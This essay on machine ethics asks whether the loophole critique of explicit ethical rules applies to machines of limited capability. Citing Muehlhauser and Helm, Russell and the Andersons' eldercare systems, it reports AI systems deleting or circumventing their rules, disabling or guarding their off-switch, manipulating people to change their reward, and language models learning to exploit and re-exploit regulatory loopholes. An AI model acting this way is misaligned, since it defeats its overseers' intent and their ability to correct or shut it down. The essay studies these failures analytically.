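# Ethical rules for machines of limited capability: does the loophole critique apply?

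## Machine ethics, loopholes and the strength of an agent

Machine ethics is research on building ethical decision-making into machines. Computer ethics, an older subject, deals with what people do with their computers. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, extended the concern to what the machines themselves do. They had fairly modest machines in mind, such as driverless trains, robot couriers in hospitals, and household robots that would help elderly and homebound people. They argued on practical grounds that large teams assemble modern systems from many separate parts, and engineers often cannot predict how the result will act in a new situation, so the system needs some capacity of its own to judge whether an option is acceptable.

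Some philosophers doubt that machine ethics has a coherent subject. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), weak versions apply "having an ethics" to things that nobody would normally say have one, while strong versions describe artificial moral agents that may not exist yet. Allen and colleagues avoided this dispute by asking only that machines act as if they were moral agents, which is enough for discussing rules.

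In a rule-based design, explicit ethical rules, written down or encoded in logic, govern the system's choices. The main alternative is to train a system on labelled examples and let it find its own patterns. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, reviewed 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines and found that most authors worked "top-down", turning existing human knowledge, such as an ethical theory, into guidelines for the machine. Explicit rules are attractive because they make the machine's behaviour predictable. They can be specific (keep to the speed limit) or abstract (never harm a human being). They can also be hard, meaning the machine may never break them, or soft, meaning it may trade one against another.

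Care and medicine were natural places to try machine ethics. A care robot has to decide how often to remind someone to drink or take medicine, and how long to wait before calling a relative when the person has stopped moving. The early prototypes that Allen and colleagues mention include a model that used soft duties to apply the principle of informed consent.

### What counts as a loophole

A loophole is an action that satisfies a rule as written but defeats its purpose. HMRC, the British tax authority, similarly defines tax avoidance in its *Introduction to tax avoidance* as operating within the letter of the law but not its spirit.

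The window tax, which Britain levied from 1696 to 1851, is a good example because the records survive. Schwab and Oates (2014), in *The Window Tax*, explain that Parliament wanted to tax wealth and used the number of windows, which assessors could count from the street, as an index of a house's value. From 1747 a house with nine windows or fewer was exempt, while a house with ten owed sixpence on each, so the tenth window cost five shillings. People responded by bricking up windows and building houses with fewer of them. A household that bricked up its tenth window no longer owed the tax, though it was as rich as before. In a sample of 493 houses from 1747 to 1757, mostly in Ludlow, 18.9% had exactly nine windows, while 4.3% had eight and 4.3% had ten. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a sample from Wiltshire and Hampshire over the next few years,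 28.2% of houses had seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample.

Other householders blocked their windows only until the assessor had gone, then opened them again. This broke the law, at least after 1747, when a new act set a fine of 20 shillings for each window reopened without notice. The law never made clear what a window was, and in 1848 a Cambridge professor paid tax on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar. Somebody had to decide a case the law left open; the professor had neither evaded the tax nor found a loophole. Such decisions can create new loopholes. Martin Fone writes in *Country Life* that windows twelve inches apart or less counted as one, so some builders set them in long rows.

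Not everyone who gains from a rule is exploiting it. HMRC's *Avoidance Handling Process*, a manual for tax officials, treats saving in a tax-exempt account as legitimate planning, because Parliament created the exemption for that use. To tell a loophole from an intended use, one has to know the rule's purpose, which the text often leaves out.

The same distinctions apply to machines. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) describe an agent told to keep as many gold rings as possible and to comply with its user, who asks for "some" rings. The agent complies if it hands over several and refuses if it hands over none. If it hands over exactly one, it uses a loophole, because "some" can be stretched to mean one although the user almost certainly wanted more. To exploit the loophole deliberately, the agent must represent its own goal,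 infer the user's goal, recognise that the two conflict, and notice that the request is ambiguous.

A weak machine would not meet all the demands on that list. But a machine can also find a loophole without understanding the rule's purpose, if it tries enough actions and keeps whichever scores best.

### Optimizers and optimization pressure

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls a system an optimizer only if it searches internally among options for the one that scores best on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. A robot that looks up its response in a fixed table is not an optimizer either, while one that scores four possible actions and takes the highest is a very small optimizer. Rule-based designs with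 soft rules often score actions in this way.

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) quantifies something close to it by ranking all the possible outcomes, counting those at least as good as the one the system achieved, and dividing that number by the total. The result is one in four for the best of four outcomes and one in a million for the best of a million.

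Pressure matters because the objective is usually a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the designers want. Suppose one option in a thousand is a loophole, and that option gets the highest score. A system that draws *n* options at random and takes the best will pick the loophole with probability 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*. That is 0.4% with four draws, 63% with a thousand and 98% with 4,096, though nothing about the system changes except the number of draws. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier research that the gap between the score and true quality widens with pressure, and that it comes from the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

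True quality can keep rising more slowly than the score, so a widening gap between them does not always mean a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) models strong pressure as keeping only a top-scoring fraction of the options and shrinking that fraction towards zero. The result depends on whether extreme scores come mainly from extreme quality or from extreme measurement errors. If they come mainly from quality, further selection keeps helping. As large errors become more common relative to large successes, further selection stops helping and eventually does harm.

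Keeping a machine under low pressure protects against loopholes that are rare among its options, but offers little protection against common ones. A small worked example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this by computing exactly what happens when a system picks the best of *n* outputs, for every *n* from 1 to 4,096, under two faulty proxies. The first proxy overrates two bad outputs that are rare. As *n* grows, true quality rises to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10 as selection settles on one of the bad outputs. The second proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and true quality declines from the start.

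### Five abilities that make up strength

The number of options an agent compares is only one part of its strength. Four other abilities also affect whether it can find and use a loophole.

| Ability | A weak agent | A strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing options | Scores a handful of actions that a programmer listed | Generates and scores thousands of its own |
| Planning ahead | Chooses the next action only | Works out long sequences, including steps that pay off much later |
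| Understanding rules and people | Matches its inputs to the terms of the rule | Can infer what the authors wanted and where the wording falls short of it |
| Acting on the world | Shows a message or sends an alert | Runs software, moves money, directs other machines |
| Learning in use | Behaves on its last day as on its first | Adjusts its behaviour to whatever has scored well |

Avoiding the window tax required all of these. A householder who blocked a window before the assessor came and opened it afterwards had to plan two steps ahead, understand how assessors worked, and have boards or bricks. Going from nine windows to seven after 1761 required learning, or at least reading the new act.

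A system's option set is all the actions or plans it can consider when it chooses, and it depends partly on the system's ability to plan and act. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) argues that an agent using software tools searches only the sequences of actions it can reach, and that failing tools or a short memory put some states out of reach. If no reachable plan contains a loophole, comparing more plans will not produce one. A designer may therefore be able to make a machine safer by removing one of its tools, without changing how it reasons.

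Understanding is harder to classify, because the same knowledge can let an agent exploit a rule or follow it as intended. The agent's goals determine which it does.

Continued learning should be considered separately from competence, because a highly competent system may no longer be learning. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, treats the two as separable both in principle and in practice. Learning is a danger to rules because a machine that hits a loophole once by accident can learn to use it repeatedly.

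A weak agent compares few options, plans only a short way ahead, knows little about the world and can affect little of it. Real systems are often weak in some of these respects and strong in others. A chess program searches an enormous number of moves to great depth, but it knows nothing about people and can affect only the board. Allen and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a credit card company's computer judged Colin Allen's attempt to buy fuel suspicious because he was almost 2,000 miles from home, and his card stopped working. Nothing in their story suggests that the computer planned far ahead or understood why he was travelling, yet it could leave a driver without fuel. They also ask how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

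### A limited task and a limited machine

A domain-bounded system has one limited job, such as looking after a patient's medicines. This makes its rules easier to write because, as Tolmeijer and colleagues point out, the designer can draw on the principles of that domain, such as those of biomedical ethics, and has fewer situations to cover. But the limit applies to the task, and the machine that performs it may be capable of much more.

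Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), treats limits on a machine's goals separately from limits on its ability. Its page *Task-directed AGI* describes an advanced AI whose users give it a series of limited goals, and one variety might know enough to invent nanotechnology. A limited goal also does not guarantee that every part of the machine is limited. *Task (AI goal)* considers an imaginary broomstick whose job needs only so much effort, but a process inside it might keep optimizing its use of memory with no natural stopping point.

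A machine can also have limited ability without being limited to a narrow task. Almost three in four of the papers that Tolmeijer and colleagues reviewed proposed a general approach with no particular domain, so a narrow task cannot have kept those designs safe from exploitation. If anything did, it was probably the modest ability of the machines that the authors expected to build. Authors can rely on the weak-agent assumption, the premise that the rules will govern a weak agent, without ever stating it.

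### Two questions, and a standard for answering them

The loophole critique holds that a capable optimizer will find and use the loopholes in any explicit set of rules. Alignment researchers developed it with much stronger systems in mind than a hospital courier robot or a medication reminder. Does it apply to weak agents at all? And as machines gain different abilities, at what point do rules stop being adequate?

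"Adequate" needs a definition, because rules can look adequate when they are tested only on favourable cases. Allen and colleagues described what a good set of constraints would achieve as "bounded morality", in which the machine behaves inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the general constraints its designers predicted. That condition is too generous for a home robot, because its designers do not choose what happens in the home. Rules are adequate if they produce acceptable behaviour in the situations the system will actually meet, including those its designers did not list. They need not cover every imaginable situation, so a medication robot's rules can be adequate without covering how to steer a runaway train.

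Tolmeijer and colleagues found no neutral benchmark for acceptable behaviour. Public opinion varies between cultures, experts in ethics disagree, and the law doesn't cover most everyday conduct. They also observed that in many ordinary domains dilemmas are rare and people largely agree on what decent behaviour is. That agreement is usually enough to judge a machine with a mundane job.

Situations the rules don't cover are a more serious difficulty. If a machine must follow its rules strictly, every exception requires an amendment, and Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a rule can grow extremely long this way. Rules can also conflict, and ranking them in advance works only if the designers have thought of all the relevant ones. A machine can fail in either way without searching for loopholes, so even if the loophole critique doesn't apply to weak agents, their rules may still be inadequate.

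## What kind of agent the loophole critique assumes

Machine ethicists seldom stated the weak-agent assumption, and one of the plainest descriptions of it comes from their critics. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009) observed that the field typically designs for agents that can act on their own more than the machines of the day but less than humans. In the setting they described, people would develop the designs step by step, and the agents would work within human society.

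Shulman and colleagues wrote that these conditions greatly simplify the designer's problem. A machine of modest ability finds fewer ways round a rule. Step-by-step development lets people watch one version misbehave before they build the next. A machine surrounded by people depends on them for electricity and repairs, and they can switch it off. Shulman and colleagues accepted that the conditions describe the near future well. They objected only that the conditions need not hold for agents with human-level or greater abilities, so their objection doesn't apply to the hospital courier or the medication reminder.

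### The Golem Genie

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discuss a far more capable machine, a "machine superoptimizer" that is extremely good at achieving its goals, whatever they are, in many different environments. They avoided the word "superintelligence" because people associate intelligence with modesty and honesty.

Muehlhauser and Helm's argument starts from a thought experiment in which an unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years to collect a set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe without exception. If somebody gives it hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that pleasure is the only good, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience available. They call it the Golem Genie, after the golem of Jewish folklore, which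 in some stories does exactly what it is told, and in one retelling polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.

"The Singularity and Machine Ethics" traces the bad outcomes to two properties of the genie, superpower and literalness. Superpower means it can reshape reality, and so reaches its goals by methods people would not expect. The genie is also literal, in that it recognises only precise specifications and acts without common sense.

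An agent needs both literalness and great capability to fill the universe with tiny minds, or to minimise human suffering by killing everyone painlessly, as the genie does. It needs only literalness to ruin the dish, and a cheap machine with a polishing pad and no instruction to stop could ruin a dish just as thoroughly. A bedside device with the goal of minimising the pain that patients report has no means of killing anybody, but if it also controls how often it asks about pain, it can reduce the amount reported by asking less often.

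An essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies separates the same two strands by rewriting the thought experiment as a formal argument. One premise is that any superintelligent AI is likely to be vastly more powerful than people, and another is that its goals are likely to contradict or undermine theirs. The essay treats the premise about power as controversial even for a superintelligence, since some people think engineers could confine such a system to a "box" from which it could not act on the world. That premise is plainly false for a robot that carries linen along a corridor, but the premise about goals may still be true, because a designer can specify a goal badly however little power the machine has.

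### Rules outside the goals and rules within them

Muehlhauser and Helm then consider ethical rules directly, in two cases.

In the first case, the machine pursues some goal, and rules separate from that goal forbid certain actions or consequences. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that a superoptimizer would recognise the rules as obstacles and do all it could to remove or circumvent them. It could delete the part of its own program that contains them, or build new machines without them. People would have to out-think it to keep the rules in force.

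Every step of this argument except the first, that the rules keep the machine from a higher score, assumes a highly capable machine. The machine must have a model of itself in which the rules appear as obstacles. It must be able to rewrite its own program or build other machines, and people must fail to anticipate this. A medication reminder that cannot write to its own program memory cannot delete a rule, no matter how much higher it would score without it.

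A 2011 forum discussion, *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?*, contains a shorter version of the same reasoning. According to one reply, a machine built to maximise its utility will treat any rule that limits its utility as an obstacle, and will get past it if it is smart enough. Intelligence gives the machine the means to get past the rule, but the motive comes from its being a maximiser. A designer decides whether to build a maximiser when choosing an architecture, and a small machine can be one as easily as a large one.

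In the second case, the designer makes avoiding harm to humans one of the machine's goals, so the machine has no reason to delete the rule. Muehlhauser and Helm object that "harm" and "humans" are both ambiguous, and that making them precise brings back the problem with pleasure. If harm means pain in the nervous system, for instance, a superoptimizer could comply by drugging everyone. The fault is in the definition, and a machine can expose it just by applying the definition literally. Superpower only determines how many people are harmed. A pill dispenser with the same definition would class a painless overdose as harmless, and if giving a double dose is one of its ordinary actions, it doesn't need to search for that option.

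We can therefore learn almost nothing about weak agents from the first case, but the second applies to them on a smaller scale. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm quote a 1984 warning by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that the wider the range of methods people leave to a servant, the more they expose themselves to accidents. The danger therefore grows with what the previous section called the option set.

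### Machines smarter than the people who wrote the rules

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox make the stronger claim that simple constraints on behaviour have no value once AIs are smarter than humans and can bypass them. They propose that engineers instead build machines that have cooperation as a goal from the start and keep the same goals as they improve themselves.

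The claim in their abstract is broader than their argument. In the abstract, they say that proposals to limit the bad effects of AIs by constraining their behaviour are misguided, without specifying how intelligent the AIs must be. But their argument in the body of the paper depends on the machine being smarter than the people who wrote its rules, so it doesn't cover weaker machines. They think a humanlike morality, backed by law and trade, may be enough while AIs are close to human intelligence, and they regard research on narrow AI, such as mail sorting and spellchecking, as ethical and no existential risk.

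They do make one claim about rules that doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is. They write that the general consensus seems to be that no set of rules can capture every possible situation, and that rules can interact in unforeseen ways. They also caution that Isaac Asimov, whose stories about robots going wrong under three laws are the usual illustration, needed the laws to fail in order to have a plot.

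The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the most compact statement of the critique in *Human Compatible* (2019), where he responds to a proposal from the logician Moshe Vardi. A robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Vardi suggested adding a prohibition to the goal, so that the robot must fetch the coffee without disabling the switch. Russell replies that the robot could obey this and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas, or zap anyone who came near. He compares writing such prohibitions to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have failed to do for thousands of years.

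Russell's "loophole principle" applies to a machine that is "sufficiently intelligent" and has "an incentive to bring about some condition". He writes that it is "generally going to be impossible for mere humans to write prohibitions" that stop such a machine from doing so, or from doing "something effectively equivalent".

The machine's incentive matters as much as its intelligence, and Russell's remedy is to change the incentive. He argues that the best way to prevent tax avoidance is to make sure the taxpayer wants to pay, and that the best way to deal with a misbehaving AI is to make sure it wants to defer to humans. A machine that looks up its responses in a table has no incentive to do anything, so the loophole principle does not apply to it.

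The principle is also about prohibitions, which leave open everything they fail to mention. Many simple machines can instead take only the few actions that a programmer has listed, and Russell's wording doesn't cover such a list. The list gives more protection when its entries are narrow, like "sound the chime", because a broad entry like "run a command on the hospital's computer" permits nearly anything.

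Russell does not say how intelligent a machine must be to count as "sufficiently intelligent". The phrase "mere humans" suggests a machine more intelligent than any person, but his comparison with tax suggests a lower threshold. The householders who bricked up their tenth window to avoid tax were no more intelligent than the members of Parliament who drafted the law. But they could respond to a law already written, and there were many of them, each with a bill to reduce. If tax avoidance is a fair model, a machine can get around a rule without being more intelligent than its author.

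Intelligence also has many dimensions, so there is no single line for it to cross. The technology writer Kevin Kelly concludes from this that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Russell responds in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on the book, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people but survive only because people allow it. This is a good reply to Kelly, but it means that "sufficiently intelligent" has to be read as "having the particular abilities that this loophole requires".

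Two examples in *Human Compatible* show that skill at a task does not always bring the ability to cheat at it. AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go better than any human, learned by receiving a reward of +1 for each win. The obvious way to cheat would have been to alter the code that awarded the +1, but AlphaGo could not do this. Its world consisted of the 361 points on the board, its only action was to place a stone, and it had no information about the computer it ran on. Russell attributes this partly to an artificial separation between the program and its surroundings, and partly to AlphaGo not being very intelligent. He imagines a more capable successor that works out that something exists beyond the board, signals to people through patterns of stones and persuades them to change its reward.

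The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are the reverse case. Russell says they are not particularly intelligent, but they influence billions of people. Their designers wanted them to show people things they would like to click on. According to Russell, the algorithms also learned to get more clicks by changing the users, since people with more extreme views are easier to predict. He blames the algorithms for the resurgence of fascism, among other things. That is a lot to attribute to one mechanism, but the mechanism itself is plausible. It requires continued learning and a very large audience, but little understanding and no long-term planning.

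### The critique in numbered premises

These versions of the critique share a structure. The table separates the premises more finely than any one version does and marks those that fail for a weak agent.

| | Premise | Is it true of a weak agent? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some actions satisfy the rules as written and defeat their purpose. | Yes. This depends on the rules. |
| 2 | At least one of those actions is in the machine's option set. | **Often false.** The machine can do very little. |
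| 3 | The machine has an incentive, because the loophole scores higher on what it pursues than the intended behaviour does. | It depends on the design. False of a lookup table, possibly true of a machine that scores four actions. |
| 4 | The machine's search or learning will find the loophole. | **Usually false**, unless the loophole is common among the options. |
| 5 | The people in charge will neither foresee the loophole nor notice and close it in time. | **Usually false** if the machine has few actions and people watch it work. |
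| | Therefore the machine will exploit the loophole, and the rules will not prevent it. | Does not follow if any premise is false. |

Premises 2, 4 and 5 depend on the Golem Genie's superpower. Its literalness supports premise 3, since a machine that gives no weight to a rule's purpose loses nothing by defeating that purpose. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), a more recent argument in numbered steps, similarly assumes a powerful agent in only some of its steps. The step that attempts to specify human values will be imperfect has no condition on power. A later step is that restrictions will by default fail against "a sufficiently powerful agent", in part because the agent can take actions that nobody foresaw.

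The loophole critique applies only if all five premises are true, so a designer can avoid it by making any one of them false. This can exempt weak machines and some strong ones. AlphaGo had enormous search power, but premise 2 was false of it because no sequence of moves could change how its reward was determined.

It also means that a machine weak in most respects can lose its protection when one ability improves. Premise 4 has turned out to require much less capability than the talk of superintelligence suggested. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built 72 simulated environments, each with its own social rules. They trained language models in them by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs like a model's high-scoring ones more likely. The models learned to produce strategies that technically complied with the rules but defeated the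 regulators' intent.

The forum essay *can we rely on law* adds that many of the experiment's simulated rules came from historical regulations with loopholes that people had already found and closed. The models rediscovered 61.25% of those loopholes without being prompted to look for any. When the researchers patched the rules, the models refined their strategies to get round the wording of the patches. These results came from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is a mid-sized system and not a superoptimizer.

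Repeated selection seems to have mattered more than raw intelligence. In an environment about social media engagement, a baseline that used iterated prompting without changing the model's parameters reached a maximum score of 720, while reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that. Muehlhauser and Helm had expressly set aside the reinforcement learning agents of their day because such agents might never become superintelligent. Agents trained this way can evidently find loopholes without becoming superintelligent.

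The experiment is evidence for premises 3 and 4, but it provides less evidence about premise 2. The models proposed strategies inside a sandbox, where a proposal was enough to earn a score. Outside the sandbox, a system that can only print suggestions for a human reader cannot carry them out, although the reader might.

### Why weakness is not the same as safety

The critique shows that rules fail if the machine is a strong agent with an incentive to get round them. This machine is not a strong agent, but it does not follow that its rules will hold.

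The loophole critique describes one way for rules to fail. Concluding that rules will work for a machine too weak to cause that failure is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. It is like concluding that a burglar can't get into a house because he doesn't have the key, when somebody may have left a window open. Rules for a weak machine can still fail in ways the critique doesn't describe.

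Before Muehlhauser and Helm discuss superoptimizers and rules, they describe problems that can affect any rule-abiding machine, however weak. These include the conflicts and gaps described earlier, along with two more. A single rule can be impossible to keep, as when a machine must never harm humans and every available action, including doing nothing, will harm someone. Even rules that are complete and consistent can cause trouble when a machine applies them one after another, a point Muehlhauser and Helm take from the philosopher Philip Pettit.

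A weak machine can arrive at a loophole without searching for one. Suppose a hospital courier robot must never stand in a doorway for more than thirty seconds, because people need to get through. The robot stops in a doorway to wait for a nurse. At thirty seconds it reverses to comply with the rule, the timer resets, and it rolls forward again to the place where it was told to wait. It never breaks the rule, but it blocks the door for most of the afternoon, without comparing plans or having any notion of what the rule is for.

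Suppose, using invented figures, that out of a thousand situations a home robot meets, ten offer a loophole worth exploiting, and in forty others the rules conflict or give no answer. A strong optimizer might exploit all ten loopholes. A weak machine might miss them all and still behave badly in the other forty situations. A designer who relied only on keeping the machine weak would remove a fifth of the possible failures and leave the rest unexamined.

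The inference can be repaired by adding the premise that the rules handle the situations the machine will meet. That premise needs evidence from testing in the homes or wards where the machine will work, and facts about the machine's intelligence cannot establish it.

The word "safe" can also mislead. When Yampolskiy and Fox say that narrow AI presents no existential risk, they mean that a system such as a mail sorter will not cause human extinction. A pill dispenser could meet that standard and still kill a patient.

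### The machine ethicists' side

Colin Allen, whose work with Wallach and Smit helped to define the field, was sceptical about the "singularity", the predicted moment when machines suddenly overtake human intelligence. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, an essay published in The New York Times on Christmas Day 2011, he wrote that believers extrapolate from the doubling of computing power every 18 months and assume that intelligence is fundamentally a computational process. He thought that neuroscience and cognitive science were giving reasons to doubt this. It seemed to him that machines that could follow moral principles, let alone understand them, were a remote prospect.

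He still took the morality of machines seriously, because they were already working with little human oversight in the same physical spaces as people. His worries also differed from the critics' and could come true even with machines too weak to outwit anyone. *Colin Allen on Moral Machines in the NYTimes* (2012), a post on the Moral Machines blog, quotes him asking whether talk of artificial moral agents might contribute to dehumanisation, reduce human autonomy and lower the barriers to war.

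The most searching objection to his essay came from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, in a comment beneath it, and did not concern superintelligence. As a particularist, Dancy holds that a consideration which counts in favour of an action in one situation may not count in another that differs only slightly, and that no set of principles determines when this happens. He gave the example of negligence. No general criteria settle whether somebody was negligent, yet people who understand the concept can tell case by case, which is why American tort law leaves the question to juries. On his view, people want a machine to pick the appropriate option, whether or not it follows principles.

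Allen accepted much of this. He proposed to treat a principle such as maximising welfare as a rule of thumb, which points to something that often matters and may matter here, and he agreed that no higher principle decides between rules of thumb when they conflict. But he rejected what he called an "all-or-nothing view" of what people can want and expect from current technology. He wrote that even if nobody should attempt full moral agency, he would need a much more detailed case about the risks to be persuaded that nobody should attempt something more limited. Dancy then corrected Allen's account of his view. He had said that nobody knows how to build machines that follow moral principles in the right way, not that nobody knows how to build machines with subtle judgement. He had even suggested that connectionist machines, which learn from examples, might acquire judgement somewhat as children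 do.

Allen's request for a more detailed case is fair, and the loophole critique does not provide one. It concerns machines that rewrite their own programs, so it gives no reason to abandon a reminder service. But the weak-agent assumption does not answer Dancy's objection, which applies to limited machines too and may even be a bigger problem for them. If good conduct depends on noticing small differences between situations, a machine that notices very little will apply its rules in the wrong places.

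"Something more limited" is also ambiguous. Allen meant less than full moral agency, which limits how well the machine can judge but not what it can do. His colleague Wendell Wallach was aware of the difference. In Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, he mentions service robots for elderly and homebound people, but adds that harm to many people at once is most likely to come from the computers that control power grids, financial networks and weapons.

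### A forecast or a design choice

Machine ethicists mostly took the weak-agent assumption from the machines around them rather than arguing for it. Wallach, introducing an issue of Philosophy Now on the subject, calls the state of AI research relatively primitive and infers that, for the foreseeable future, machine morality will mainly be about making autonomous systems safe and keeping their actions in line with human values. Allen went further and gave reasons, concerning the science of the mind, to expect slow progress. These reasons support a forecast that machines will stay weak for some time, but they do not show that rules need weak machines or how a designer would know when a machine had stopped being weak.

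This kind of forecast was reasonable in 2006, and even Shulman and colleagues granted something like it in 2009. But it could not hold indefinitely, and after the results of Liu and colleagues, nobody can assume that an available system is too weak to find a loophole.

*Artificial Intelligence in Service of Human Needs* also starts from the state of technology, describing present and near-future AI as "semi-autonomous" because its ability to choose and act is limited in several ways. But it adds that creating AI with human-level autonomy may be morally problematic even if it becomes possible. This is a different reason to keep machines limited on purpose, and it would still apply if the technology improved. The machine ethicists Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson made a similar practical choice when they restricted their systems to limited domains.

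The assumption can still be true today if an engineer designs the machine that way. An engineer can build a reminder device that chooses among a handful of listed actions, and premises 2 and 4 will be false of it, just as they would have been twenty years ago. But the engineer has to check that they are false, and check again whenever someone gives the device a new tool or replaces the software that chooses its actions.

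## How a medication-reminder robot applies its ethical principle

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, programmed a medication-reminder robot to choose among a few listed actions by applying an ethical principle. They used Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, and described the work in *Robot Be Good* (Scientific American, 2010). Nao could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, hold a simple conversation and e-mail an overseer. As far as the Andersons knew, no earlier robot had used an ethical principle to choose its actions.

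The overseer, usually a doctor, enters when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could cause, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the dose should do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses these to calculate how far each option satisfies or violates three duties, which are to make sure the patient benefits from the medicine, to prevent harm, and to respect the patient's autonomy, meaning a competent adult's right to decide. Reminding the patient too often or calling the overseer too soon violates the third duty.

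The levels change as the hours pass. The robot reminds the patient when reminding becomes preferable to not reminding. It accepts a refusal while little is at stake, and it notifies the overseer when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit. As an invented example, suppose a dose is due at 10 a.m. and missing it will do considerable harm (level 2) within eight hours. If the level rises evenly, it reaches 1 at 2 p.m., and the robot e-mails the doctor. If the medicine offers only a little extra comfort and missing it does no harm, the robot never e-mails anyone. All of this depends on the doctor entering correct information.

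Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, imagine a fuller version called EthEl, short for Ethical Eldercare Robot, in an assisted living facility. A resident who is busy talking tells EthEl that he will take his medicine later. The robot accepts this and continues its rounds. By the second reminder the stakes are higher, because a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without the dose. When he ignores the robot, it explains why it cannot accept another delay. He still doesn't answer, so it fetches a nurse.

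### Learning a principle from four cases

The Andersons started from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which binds a person unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross left people to settle conflicts between duties by intuition, but a machine needs a procedure. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) extracted a principle for settling these conflicts from ethicists' judgements about particular cases, rather than writing it by hand.

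The program MedEthEx advises health workers on a single dilemma. A competent adult has refused a recommended treatment, and the worker can either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action gets a whole-number score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the greatest satisfaction. The duty differential is one action's score minus the other's. If a patient refuses an antibiotic that would probably save his life, trying again scores +2 on preventing harm and accepting scores −2, so the differential for accepting is −2 − 2 = −4.

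The program learned from four cases. The table gives the differentials for the right answer minus the wrong one.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right answer | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine that would only ease the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
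| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, in the false belief that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, because depression has resigned him to it | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Fixed weights cannot reproduce these answers. If the weights for harm, benefit and autonomy are *h*, *b* and *a*, the chemotherapy case requires *h* + *b* to be greater than *a*, and the antibiotic case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4(*h* + *b*). The second condition makes *a* greater than *h* + *b*, so no positive weights satisfy both. Autonomy outweighs everything else when the patient's decision is fully autonomous but can be outweighed when it isn't, so the program needs a more flexible rule than a weighted sum.

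Anderson and colleagues used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that looks for general logical rules to fit a set of examples. Each case supplies a positive example, in which the first action is preferable to the second, and a negative example, in which the two actions are swapped. The learned rule must be true of all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In English, the rule MedEthEx found is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or lose a great deal of benefit.

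The dilemma has 18 possible cases, which combine three levels of harm at stake, three levels of benefit, and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The rule learned from only four of them gave the accepted answer in the other 14. However, Anderson and colleagues took the accepted answers from a book by two bioethicists and from their own project's ethicist. All 14 cases were also new combinations of duties and levels that the designers had already defined.

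### GenEth and its test

Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, turned the method into a general tool that develops a principle for any domain in dialogue with an ethicist. A principle compares two actions, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Writing Δ*d* for the differential on duty *d*, *a*₁ is preferable if

(Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,₁ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,₁) or … or (Δ*d*₁ ≥ *v*₁,ₘ and … and Δ*d*ₙ ≥ *v*ₙ,ₘ).

Each bracket is a clause, and each *v* is a lower bound. An action has to meet every bound in at least one clause. A bound set at the lowest possible value imposes no condition.

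One GenEth example concerns a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver avoids an object by moving into a clear lane, and the ethicist judges that the car should leave the driver in control. That choice scores 2 higher on respect for the driver's autonomy and the same on everything else. GenEth starts with every bound at its minimum, which allows any comparison, including the reversed case, where taking control is preferred and the autonomy difference is −2. It then raises the autonomy bound to −1, just enough to exclude the reversed case.

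In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control. Taking control scores +2 on staying in lane and −2 on autonomy, so the existing clause would reject it. GenEth adds a second clause that requires at least +1 on staying in lane and sets no condition on autonomy. It also tightens the first clause so that it rejects the reverse of this case. GenEth raises bounds only as far as the cases require, and anything no case has ruled out stays permitted.

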